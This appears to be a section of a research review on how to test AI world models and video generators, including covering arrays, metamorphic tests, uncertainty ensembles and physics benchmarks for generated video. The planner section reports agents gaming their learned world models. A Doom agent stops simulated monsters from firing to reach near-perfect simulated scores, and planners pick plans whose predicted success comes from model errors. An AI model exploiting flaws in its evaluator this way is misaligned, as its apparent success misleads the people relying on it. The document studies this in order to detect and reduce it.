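Covering arrays are useful if failures depend on only a few conditions at a time. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that failures in ordinary software usually do, based on 329 error reports on a NASA data system and on earlier studies. Testing all pairs of conditions would have revealed 97% of the faults in 109 recalled medical devices, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and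 none needed more than six.

The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that tests of all four-way to six-way combinations detected every fault that exhaustive testing did, though this doesn't guarantee the same for other software. For 20 conditions with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover all four-way combinations, while exhaustive testing would take 10²⁰.

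A failure that depends on few conditions can still be hard to find. The Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4, which caused an error in converting a number. Although this failure involved a single condition, a covering array built from Ariane 4's range of velocities would have missed it.

It is unclear whether the interaction rule holds for neural networks. A line of ordinary code typically checks one or two variables, but each layer of a network can mix all its inputs. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly two parts of an input, such as two patches of an image, affect each other's contribution to the output. These interactions were strong when few other patches were visible and when nearly all were, but weak in between. If failures follow the same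 pattern, some will depend on almost the entire scene, and tests of pairs or triples of conditions will miss them. But image patches are not conditions like lighting, and a strong interaction is not necessarily a failure.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of four image classifiers and one text classifier on altered inputs. If blurring, scaling and a change of contrast separately reduced a classifier's accuracy to 90%, 80% and 70%, and their effects were independent, its accuracy under all three would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Because the effects may not be independent, the team trained another model on the results for inputs with one or two alterations, and it predicted the results for three and four with an aggregate error below 7%.

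Average accuracy under combined conditions is therefore fairly predictable, at least for these classifiers. That predictability is weak evidence about rare failures, because they hardly change an average. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and world models make long rollouts in which the order of events matters.

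### Conclusions about untested cases

To conclude anything about untested cases, we need an assumption about the model or the environment. The weakest useful assumption is smoothness, meaning that the error changes by at most L per unit of speed. If the error is e at a tested speed, then at a distance d from that speed it is at most

e + L · d.

Suppose e = 0.01, L = 0.2, and the tests are 0.1 apart from speed 1 to speed 4. No speed in this range is more than 0.05 from a test, so the error is at most 0.02. At speed 6, the limit is 0.41, which is too high to be useful. Smoothness therefore gives a useful limit on the error between tests, but only a little way beyond them. The number of tests needed also grows quickly with the number of conditions. A grid with 31 values for each of six conditions has almost 900 million points.

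Developers cannot confirm L by testing alone, because the error could jump between two tests. This is a practical problem when objects collide, because a tiny change in a ball's direction can decide whether it hits another ball. A tiny error in the model can therefore produce a completely different outcome.

A test result applies to many more cases when the environment and the network share a known symmetry. If both behave the same way in every direction, for example, a test in one direction counts for all directions, but not for new speeds.

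Verifying a model's mechanism gives the strongest evidence that it will generalise. In the video model of Li and colleagues, a fixed calculation adds the velocity to the position, and reading the code confirms that it does so at every speed. Only the learned parts, such as the network that finds the coordinates, still need testing at new speeds. A successful probe is not enough to verify a mechanism, and even a fully verified model can be wrong if the environment stops following the law built into the model.

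### Tests of relations

Sometimes developers don't know the right answer for a new situation but do know how two answers should be related. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. The tester runs the program on an input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and compares the outputs. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu et al., 2025) gives the example f(x) = −f(−x), which a tester can check without knowing the correct value of f(x). The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea of metamorphic testing to Chen.

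Developers can test a world model f against the equivariance condition f(g·x) = g·f(x). If g is a mirror reflection, a mirrored scene should give a mirrored outcome. For example, if the model predicts that a ball moving right at speed 6 will travel 5 units, it should predict the same distance for a ball moving left at speed 6. If the distances differ, at least one prediction is wrong, although the test does not show which. Developers can run this test at speeds for which they have no recordings.

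A model can pass the mirror test and still be wrong if it makes the same error on a case and its mirror image. For example, the rule that halves speeds above 4 treats left and right alike, so it passes at every speed.

A different relation, time reversal, exposes the halving rule. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example that an object recogniser should find the same objects in a video played forwards or backwards. If the modelled world has no friction, the reverse of a correct prediction should also be correct. Under the halving rule, the model predicts that a ball starting at speed 6 continues at speed 3. The last few frames of that video, in reverse order, show a ball at speed 3, and from these the model predicts that the ball stays at that speed. In the full reversed video the ball speeds up to 6, so the two predictions conflict.

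Each relation that a test checks must hold in the environment. Time reversal does not hold for a ball slowed by friction, and a mirror-symmetry test would wrongly penalise a driving model for predicting that cars keep to one side of the road.

### Searching for failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly, and adversarial search is often faster. It starts with an ordinary input and repeatedly changes it to increase the model's error. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows a mosaic of coloured blocks, produced by a similar search, that an image classifier labels as a tabby cat with 99% probability.

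A failure found by search is conclusive, because anyone can reproduce it. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a better search might still find a failure. The rule of three does not apply, since the search doesn't sample situations from a known distribution. Developers also need a way to recognise a failure. They can compare the model's prediction with the correct outcome from a simulator or, if they have no simulator, search for scenes where the model's predictions fail a consistency check such as the mirror test.

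### How planners exploit a model's errors

A planner also searches, but for actions with a good predicted outcome. A predicted outcome can be good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong, and the prediction alone does not show which.

Suppose a model wrongly predicts an excellent outcome for 0.3% of plans. It has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A planner that compares 9,000 random plans will encounter about 27 of these errors, and if they have the best predicted outcomes, it will choose one of them. The failure rate rises from 0.3% of random plans to 100% of chosen plans. In the earlier notation, W is about 333, and the limit W × 3/n is 100%.

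*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that exploited errors in its world model. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a game based on Doom, where the score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model on 10,000 games played at random, then trained the agent entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

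They reduced the problem by raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its predictions more random.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores inside the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the agent did, so the high score was not really the agent's doing. The higher temperatures are better evidence about exploitation. The added randomness made it harder for the agent to rely on any particular error, although too much made the game too hard to learn.

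*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order to reality. The main theorem covers agents that can vary their policy continuously, in environments with finitely many states and actions. In this setting, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, or the model or the environment makes them all equally good.

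The difference between the two policies may be tiny, so the paper also asks when a model can be wrong by more than ε about a pair in this way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, this cannot happen as long as

planning horizon < √(ε/δ).

Here δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, planning almost 10 steps ahead is safe. For 100 steps, δ would have to be about 0.0001. Random tests cannot determine δ, because it depends on the worst state and action, which the tests may never include.

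Planners exploit current world models too. Tian and colleagues studied latent predictors with a common planning method that runs for 30 rounds. Each round samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and the next round samples new sequences similar to those. In one task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The plans succeeded in 56% of cases after 11 rounds but in only 39% after 30, even though the predicted outcomes kept improving.

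Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 0% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This failure rate was at least 14% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

Some of these failures came from a mistake in the training data. In the two-room task, the recorded positions changed half as fast as the images showed, and the planner exploited the resulting error by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the positions raised the success rate to at least 82%. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, only 3% of planned actions were outside the training range, yet the final plan still failed on 16% of the problems solved earlier. The planner had mostly combined familiar actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

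Developers can add the planner's own mistakes to the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model on them. In driving, exploring such mistakes on the road would cause crashes, so *SAFER* (2026) stages failures offline and has an expert annotate them. Each round of training extends the model's support but also changes which plans look best, so developers have to retest the planner with the new model.

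### Estimating the model's uncertainty

A planner could avoid many of these errors if the model could indicate where its predictions are unreliable. One approach is to train an ensemble, several networks with different starting weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. The 2026 survey *World Models* describes several uses. A method called MOPO replaces the predicted reward r with

r − λu,

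where u measures the ensemble's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a plan with a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 beats one with a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4. Another method, MOReL, ends a rollout as soon as it appears to leave the support of the data.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested MOPO's penalty with a world model of a four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the robot's policy scored higher inside the model but visited more uncertain states. As the penalty increased, the gap between the model's predicted score and the simulator score shrank, but the predicted score fell too. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planning method did worse than the policy it started from unless it cut rollouts short when the ensemble disagreed.

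The members of an ensemble can also make similar wrong predictions. Suppose five ReLU networks learn how far a body falls in up to 2 seconds, and each continues beyond that in a straight line with a slope between 19.4 and 19.8 metres per second. Their predictions for 4 seconds all lie between 58.4 and 59.2 metres, more than 19 metres short of the true distance of 78.4 metres. Similarly, the FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms made the strongest storms too weak, even though they had different starting weights.

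Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores, including the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example, could separate failing plans from successful ones when the planner had already optimised both. No score ranked a random failing plan above a random successful one more than 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. The planner had searched for a predicted end state that resembled the goal, so even a failing plan seemed to end in a familiar state.

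Penalising disagreement among five networks raised the success rate in the two-room task from 39% to 61%. Checking each plan's actions against its predicted states raised it to 76%. In this method, a small network estimates, from two successive predicted states, the total movement commanded by the actions between them. The plan receives a penalty if its actions add up to a different total. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely had the problem, and in one case the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

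Large video models are too expensive to train several times, so one might instead generate several videos from one model and treat their variety as a measure of uncertainty. *CaliBench* (2026) found that this variety can be misleading. It ran six video models 32 times each on nine scenes whose outcomes have known probabilities, and the videos were far too concentrated on a small subset of the possible outcomes.

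In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to estimate uncertainty from a robot video model's internal activations. The network estimates the probability that the error in each small part of a frame is below a chosen threshold. On ordinary test videos these probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when the network gave a probability of 80%, the error was below the threshold about 80% of the time. The probabilities were less useful for locating the largest errors, as the correlations between confidence and error were only −0.17 and −0.37 for two versions of the method.

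Mei and colleagues then recorded 50 movements of a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, ten each with a new background, new lighting, more clutter, a new target object or an altered gripper. The uncertainty maps marked regions where the generated video was wrong, such as the area around an unfamiliar skeleton in the background. They report good calibration in these conditions too, but their theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution.

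Most of these changes affected what the scene looked like, and the team chose light objects to alter the gripper so that the robot would move as before. The results are therefore better evidence that the method detects unfamiliar images than that it detects unfamiliar physics. The sample is also small. Even if the estimates had been right in all ten recordings of one kind, the exact formula behind the rule of three would only put their failure rate in such conditions below 26%.

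## What current physics tests of video models cover

Every physics test of a video model needs a way to decide whether a generated video is correct. Kang and colleagues could compare the speed of a generated ball with the speed in their simulator. For large video generators, researchers use another AI model to assess whether a video looks plausible, compare the video with a recording of a real experiment, or measure whether the motion satisfies a physical relation.

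### Judgement by a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can rate any scene, including splashes and melting ice, without a recording for comparison, but it may get the physics wrong. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of those about physics. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs to detect violations of physical laws in simulated videos. The best was right 67% of the time, and most did little better than chance.

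Khanbayov and Kurban had a small vision-language model (VLM) rate 630 generated clips on a scale of 1 to 5. The ratings were almost unrelated to how closely the motion fitted a physical law, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.08 for the three generators. One clip whose motion dissolved into noise received a 5, while a clean fall received a 1. They tried only one VLM and one prompt, so larger VLMs may do better.

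Even a perfect judge of plausibility would miss some failures. A generator that replaces an unusual motion with a familiar one usually produces a plausible video, so plausibility ratings are poorly suited to showing whether a model has learned a physical rule or is reproducing familiar cases.

### Similarity to a real recording

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, each twice from three camera angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a recording, or only the final frame of that clip, usually with a description of the scene, and must generate the next five seconds.

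To score the result, a program marks the pixels where something moves in the real and generated videos and computes

IoU = (pixels marked in both) / (pixels marked in at least one).

If the motion covers 100 pixels in each video and 50 of those pixels overlap, the IoU (intersection over union) is 50/150, or about 0.33. One version ignores timing, another compares the videos frame by frame, and a third accounts for how much motion occurs at each place. The benchmark also compares the colours of the pixels. Two real takes of the same experiment reach an average IoU of only 0.678 when timing is ignored and 0.535 when the videos are compared frame by frame. The final score is therefore scaled so that the similarity between two real takes counts as 100. The best of the eight models in the original study scored 29.5.

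The method compares generated videos with real ones across many kinds of physics, but it penalises camera movements, cuts, and outcomes that differ from the real video even when they are equally possible. Sora had the lowest score in the original study, although its videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones. Motamed and colleagues expected it to score much higher if it kept the camera still.

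In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited 198 of the benchmark's videos and found further errors, with unclear prompts for 69 and motion unrelated to the experiment in 59. One prompt, for example, described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but did not indicate its speed, and in one generated video the ball stopped before reaching the duck. They corrected these problems and changed the scoring formula, which changed the ranking of the six generators they tested. The corrected scores ranged from 25.3 to 34.8.

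Better prompts alone roughly doubled Sora 2's score under the original formula, from 12.7 to 25.3, so much of its initial failure did not come from a lack of physical knowledge. The product had also changed, and its score with the original prompts fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 12.7 in April 2026. A commercial generator's score may therefore apply only to the month of the test.

Motamed and colleagues chose some unusual scenes so that imitating familiar footage would fail. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay standing. A generator that imitated ordinary domino videos would show them all falling. This is a sensible way to test whether a generator has learned a physical rule, but nobody outside the companies that train the generators can check how unusual such a scene is in the training data. The benchmark has been public since January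 2025, and developers now try to improve their scores on it, so newer generators may have trained on these scenes or similar ones.

### Measuring a physical relation

A generated video has no known scale or frame rate, which makes it hard to measure speed or gravity. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) had generators continue a picture of a ball about to fall from a known height h. If the fall takes time t, the effective gravity is 2h/t². Average effective gravity ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth.

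Someone could object that the generators were just producing slow-motion video. The team therefore sped up each generator's videos by a constant factor, but the results still varied widely from scene to scene. They then dropped two balls at once from different heights. For any gravity, scale or frame rate, the fall times should satisfy

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂.

A ball that falls from four times the height should take twice as long to land. Most of the generators violated this relation, and slow motion cannot explain why.

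*Principia* extends the idea to eight phenomena, including friction, collisions and pendulums, using more than 500 real scenes with pairs of objects. For example, two blocks of different mass on identical ramps should reach the bottom together. If F₁ and F₂ are the two quantities that should be equal, most of the tests use the score

1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

Arrival times of 10 and 15 frames give a score of 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. None of the six generators had an overall score above 0.42, although all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a benchmark of visual quality. The team had already removed videos in which the basic motion was wrong, such as a dropped object that did not move downwards, so the overall scores do not include the worst failures.

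These measurements are good evidence that the generated motion often breaks simple laws. Passing the tests would be weaker evidence that a generator had learned a law, because every real recording of two falling balls satisfies that law, and a generator could pass by imitating such recordings.

### World Models' Last Exam in Physics

The October 2026 benchmark by Gao and colleagues applies direct measurement to more than mechanics. Its 40 tasks, in nine categories, range from collisions to optics, melting and surface tension. For each task, a generator receives an opening picture and a description of an experiment. Eight generators each produced four videos per task, 1,280 in total.

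In one task, someone throws a ball at 45 degrees and it lands at the height from which it started. At this angle, the ball's upward and forward speeds at launch are equal. Call both u, and let g be gravity. The ball stops rising after a time u/g, at a height of

H = u²/(2g).

It takes the same time to come down, so its range is

R = u × 2u/g = 2u²/g.

Dividing the height by the range gives H/R = 1/4, whatever the speed or the gravity. The scale cancels too, so a throw that covers 400 pixels horizontally should rise 100 pixels.

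This calculation assumes a view from the side, no air resistance and a launch at exactly 45 degrees. At 50 degrees, the correct ratio is about 0.30. A generator that launched the ball at 50 degrees and then followed the law perfectly would lose points for not following the prompt. The ratio also doesn't depend on the strength of gravity, so a ball that moved as if on the Moon would satisfy it.

Each measurement receives a score that falls as the error grows. For example, in a task that compares two pendulums, an error of 20% halves the score. The average of these scores is the physics score P, which ranges from 0 to 100.

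A VLM separately gives each video a consistency score C, also from 0 to 100, for whether the required objects and events stay visible and identifiable. If C is at least 80, the composite score is

S = 0.15C + 0.85P.

Otherwise it is 0.15C. Because of this consistency gate, a video with perfect measured physics scores 97 if C is 80 but less than 12 if C is 79. The composite therefore mixes physical accuracy with visual consistency and prompt-following, and it depends partly on a VLM even though the physics score comes from measurements.

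ByteDance's Seedance-2.5 had the highest average, 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX1.5-5B had the lowest, 18.81. The table shows how much the results varied by task.

| Task | Lowest composite score | Highest composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 93.09 | 99.01 |
| Reflection of light | 0.00 | 96.15 |
| Free fall | 18.03 | 34.54 |
| Projectile motion | 0.00 | 39.01 |
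| Melting of ice that contains a stone | 0.00 | 15.00 |

Every free-fall video passed the gate, so the low scores on that task come from the measured motion. On the hardest tasks, only 56.9% of videos passed, so those scores partly reflect problems with consistency.

The measurements seem fairly reliable. When Gao and colleagues animated 480 videos that obeyed the laws exactly, the average physics score was 97.5. They also compared rankings of pairs of generated videos with one person's rankings. The physics scores matched that person on 51.6% of pairs, a vision-language model (VLM) on 43.4% and a second person on 56.6%. Since the two people often disagreed, human rankings are a weak standard for judging either method.

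Three of the tasks come closer than most to testing whether a model has learned a rule or only a familiar case. When plain ice floating in fresh water melts, the water level stays the same, because the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. If the ice contains a stone, the level falls. The floating ice displaces extra water to support the stone's weight, but once the stone sinks, it displaces only its own volume. If fresh ice melts in salt water, the level rises slightly, because the meltwater is less dense than salt water.

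The same law of buoyancy gives a different answer in each of the three ice tasks. Seedance-2.5 averaged 95.61 for plain ice, 46.87 for ice in salt water and 15.00 for ice with a stone. The score of 15.00 reflects full marks for consistency and none for physics. A generator that always kept the water level constant would show a similar pattern, but these scores alone don't prove that Seedance-2.5 did this. The differences are also uncertain because there were only four videos per task.

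### Changing one quantity at a time

Another test for a rule is to vary a quantity and check whether the motion changes as the law requires. In PhysWeep, Khanbayov and Kurban did this for six quantities. For gravity, they requested values of 5, 7, 9.8, 12 and 15 metres per second squared, plus four less common values between 1.6 and 25.

The main result is the slope of the measured value against the requested one. A slope of 1 means the measured value changes as much as the requested one, and 0 means the request has no effect. On simulator videos, the method gave a slope of 1.0001, so the measurement works. For gravity, the slopes were −0.015 for LTX-Video, 0.070 for CogVideoX and −0.025 for DynamiCrafter. All three are clearly below 1, but only LTX-Video's was precise enough to rule out a small response to the request.

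Khanbayov and Kurban also gave DynamiCrafter two frames that implied the strength of gravity, to check whether the written prompts caused the problem. The ball hardly fell, whatever gravity the frames implied, which suggests that the text was not the only problem. The evidence is incomplete because 10 of the 18 combinations of generator and quantity produced no measurable motion.

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of events with CausalCascade, a benchmark of 50 simulated scenes in which, for example, one collision causes the next. They gave nine video generators the opening frame and a description of each scene. The generated motion had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.194 with the simulated motion when timing was ignored, but only 0.043 when timing counted.

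When the prompt described the whole chain of events, the videos' accuracy on questions about those events rose from 0.193 to 0.325. The IoU with timing rose only to 0.067, or to 0.104 when the video could be stretched or compressed in time. Describing the events therefore helped, but much of the error remained.

The researchers also made 2,832 altered versions of the scenes by removing, moving or resizing an object or changing its mass, and tested the generators on 225 of them. Removing a domino from the middle of a row, for example, should leave the dominoes beyond the gap standing, while those before it should fall as they did in the original scene. The generators did poorly both on motion that should have changed and on motion that should have stayed the same, where even the highest IoUs were only about 0.25 to 0.30.

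This design could in principle show whether a generator has learned a rule or memorised a scene, but the generators failed too early. In an audit of 90 videos, 84.4% of the earliest failures involved inconsistent scenes or missing events, such as a chain reaction that never started. When a generator cannot produce the original chain of events, the test gives little information about whether it would change that chain correctly.

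*SCENARIO* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring only the difference between videos. Each of its 60 scenes has versions with a low and a high value of one physical quantity, and the generator uses the same random seed for all three videos of a scene. If the generator always draws a ball slightly too far to the right, the error cancels out in the comparison. A video that does not show a clear change in the quantity scores zero.

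### Altered and impossible physics

Changing a physical constant makes it harder for a model to succeed by imitating ordinary footage, which contains few examples of, say, gravity ten times as strong as Earth's. The dataset *PhysEditWorld* (2026) includes scenes with 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times normal gravity. In a representative case, the open generator Wan2.2 produced almost no acceleration at any of these settings. After fine-tuning on the dataset, it produced acceleration that increased with gravity across the three settings.

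The fine-tuned generator had learned that objects fall faster under stronger gravity, but it apparently had not learned that acceleration is proportional to gravity. Gravity was 40 times as strong in the last setting as in the first, yet the measure of acceleration rose only about 3.5-fold, from 0.177 to 0.621. This is one case, and the measure is only a rough proxy for acceleration.

Some PhysWeep prompts also specified gravity outside the everyday range. CogVideoX's results depended on the random seed for these prompts, as they did for more ordinary values. In LTX-Video's clips, the object stayed near its starting point even when the prompt specified "extremely strong gravity, like Jupiter".

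Other benchmarks include prompts for events that break physical laws. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) has an "Anti-Physics" category, intended to show whether a generator understands physics or reproduces patterns from its training data. *BRITE* (2026) has similar prompts, such as a feather falling faster than a bowling ball, but uses them to test whether a generator follows instructions.

The second interpretation is safer. A generator could draw the fast feather without having learned any law of motion, perhaps by imitating cartoons or reversed video. A generator that did not draw it might have learned the real law very well, or might have misinterpreted the prompt. Changing a physical constant is a better test because the consequences are precise. If gravity is four times as strong, every fall from rest should take half as long.

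### Zero-shot ability and unknown training data

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues take the most optimistic view of these generators in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). "Zero-shot" means performing a task without special training for it. Esmati and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that large video models are developing abilities such as compositional reasoning and an understanding of interactions. Three members of Wiedemer's team had also worked on Physics-IQ, which found severe weaknesses in earlier models.

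Later results support the claim of breadth more than the claim of reliability. On Gao and colleagues' benchmark, Seedance-2.5 scored above 90 on 7 of the 40 tasks, across six of the nine categories. It scored below 30 on eight tasks, including free fall and a collision between equal masses.

Some failures may be easy to correct. Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned a small add-on to the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan on 100 clips of a single falling ball. The average effective gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 metres per second squared, and the improvement carried over to pairs of balls and sloping ramps, which were not in the clips. A uniform speed-up could explain the higher gravity, but not the better agreement between two balls in the same video. The team suggests that the generator had already learned something about falling, and the add-on activated it. The generator could also have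 learned something new from the 100 clips, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

A zero-shot task is not necessarily out-of-distribution. Even if a generator was not trained specifically to predict reflections, its training videos probably contain thousands of mirrors. Companies rarely disclose these videos, which also limited Peddi and colleagues' study of accidents. Most benchmark scenes also show everyday things such as balls, ramps, pendulums and water, so even a perfect score could come largely from familiar cases.

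Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing quantities and combinations at random after a generator's release, which makes exact copies in the training data unlikely. They still would not know how similar the closest training clips are. The generator's developers could search the training data for similar scenes and report accuracy separately for test cases with and without close matches.
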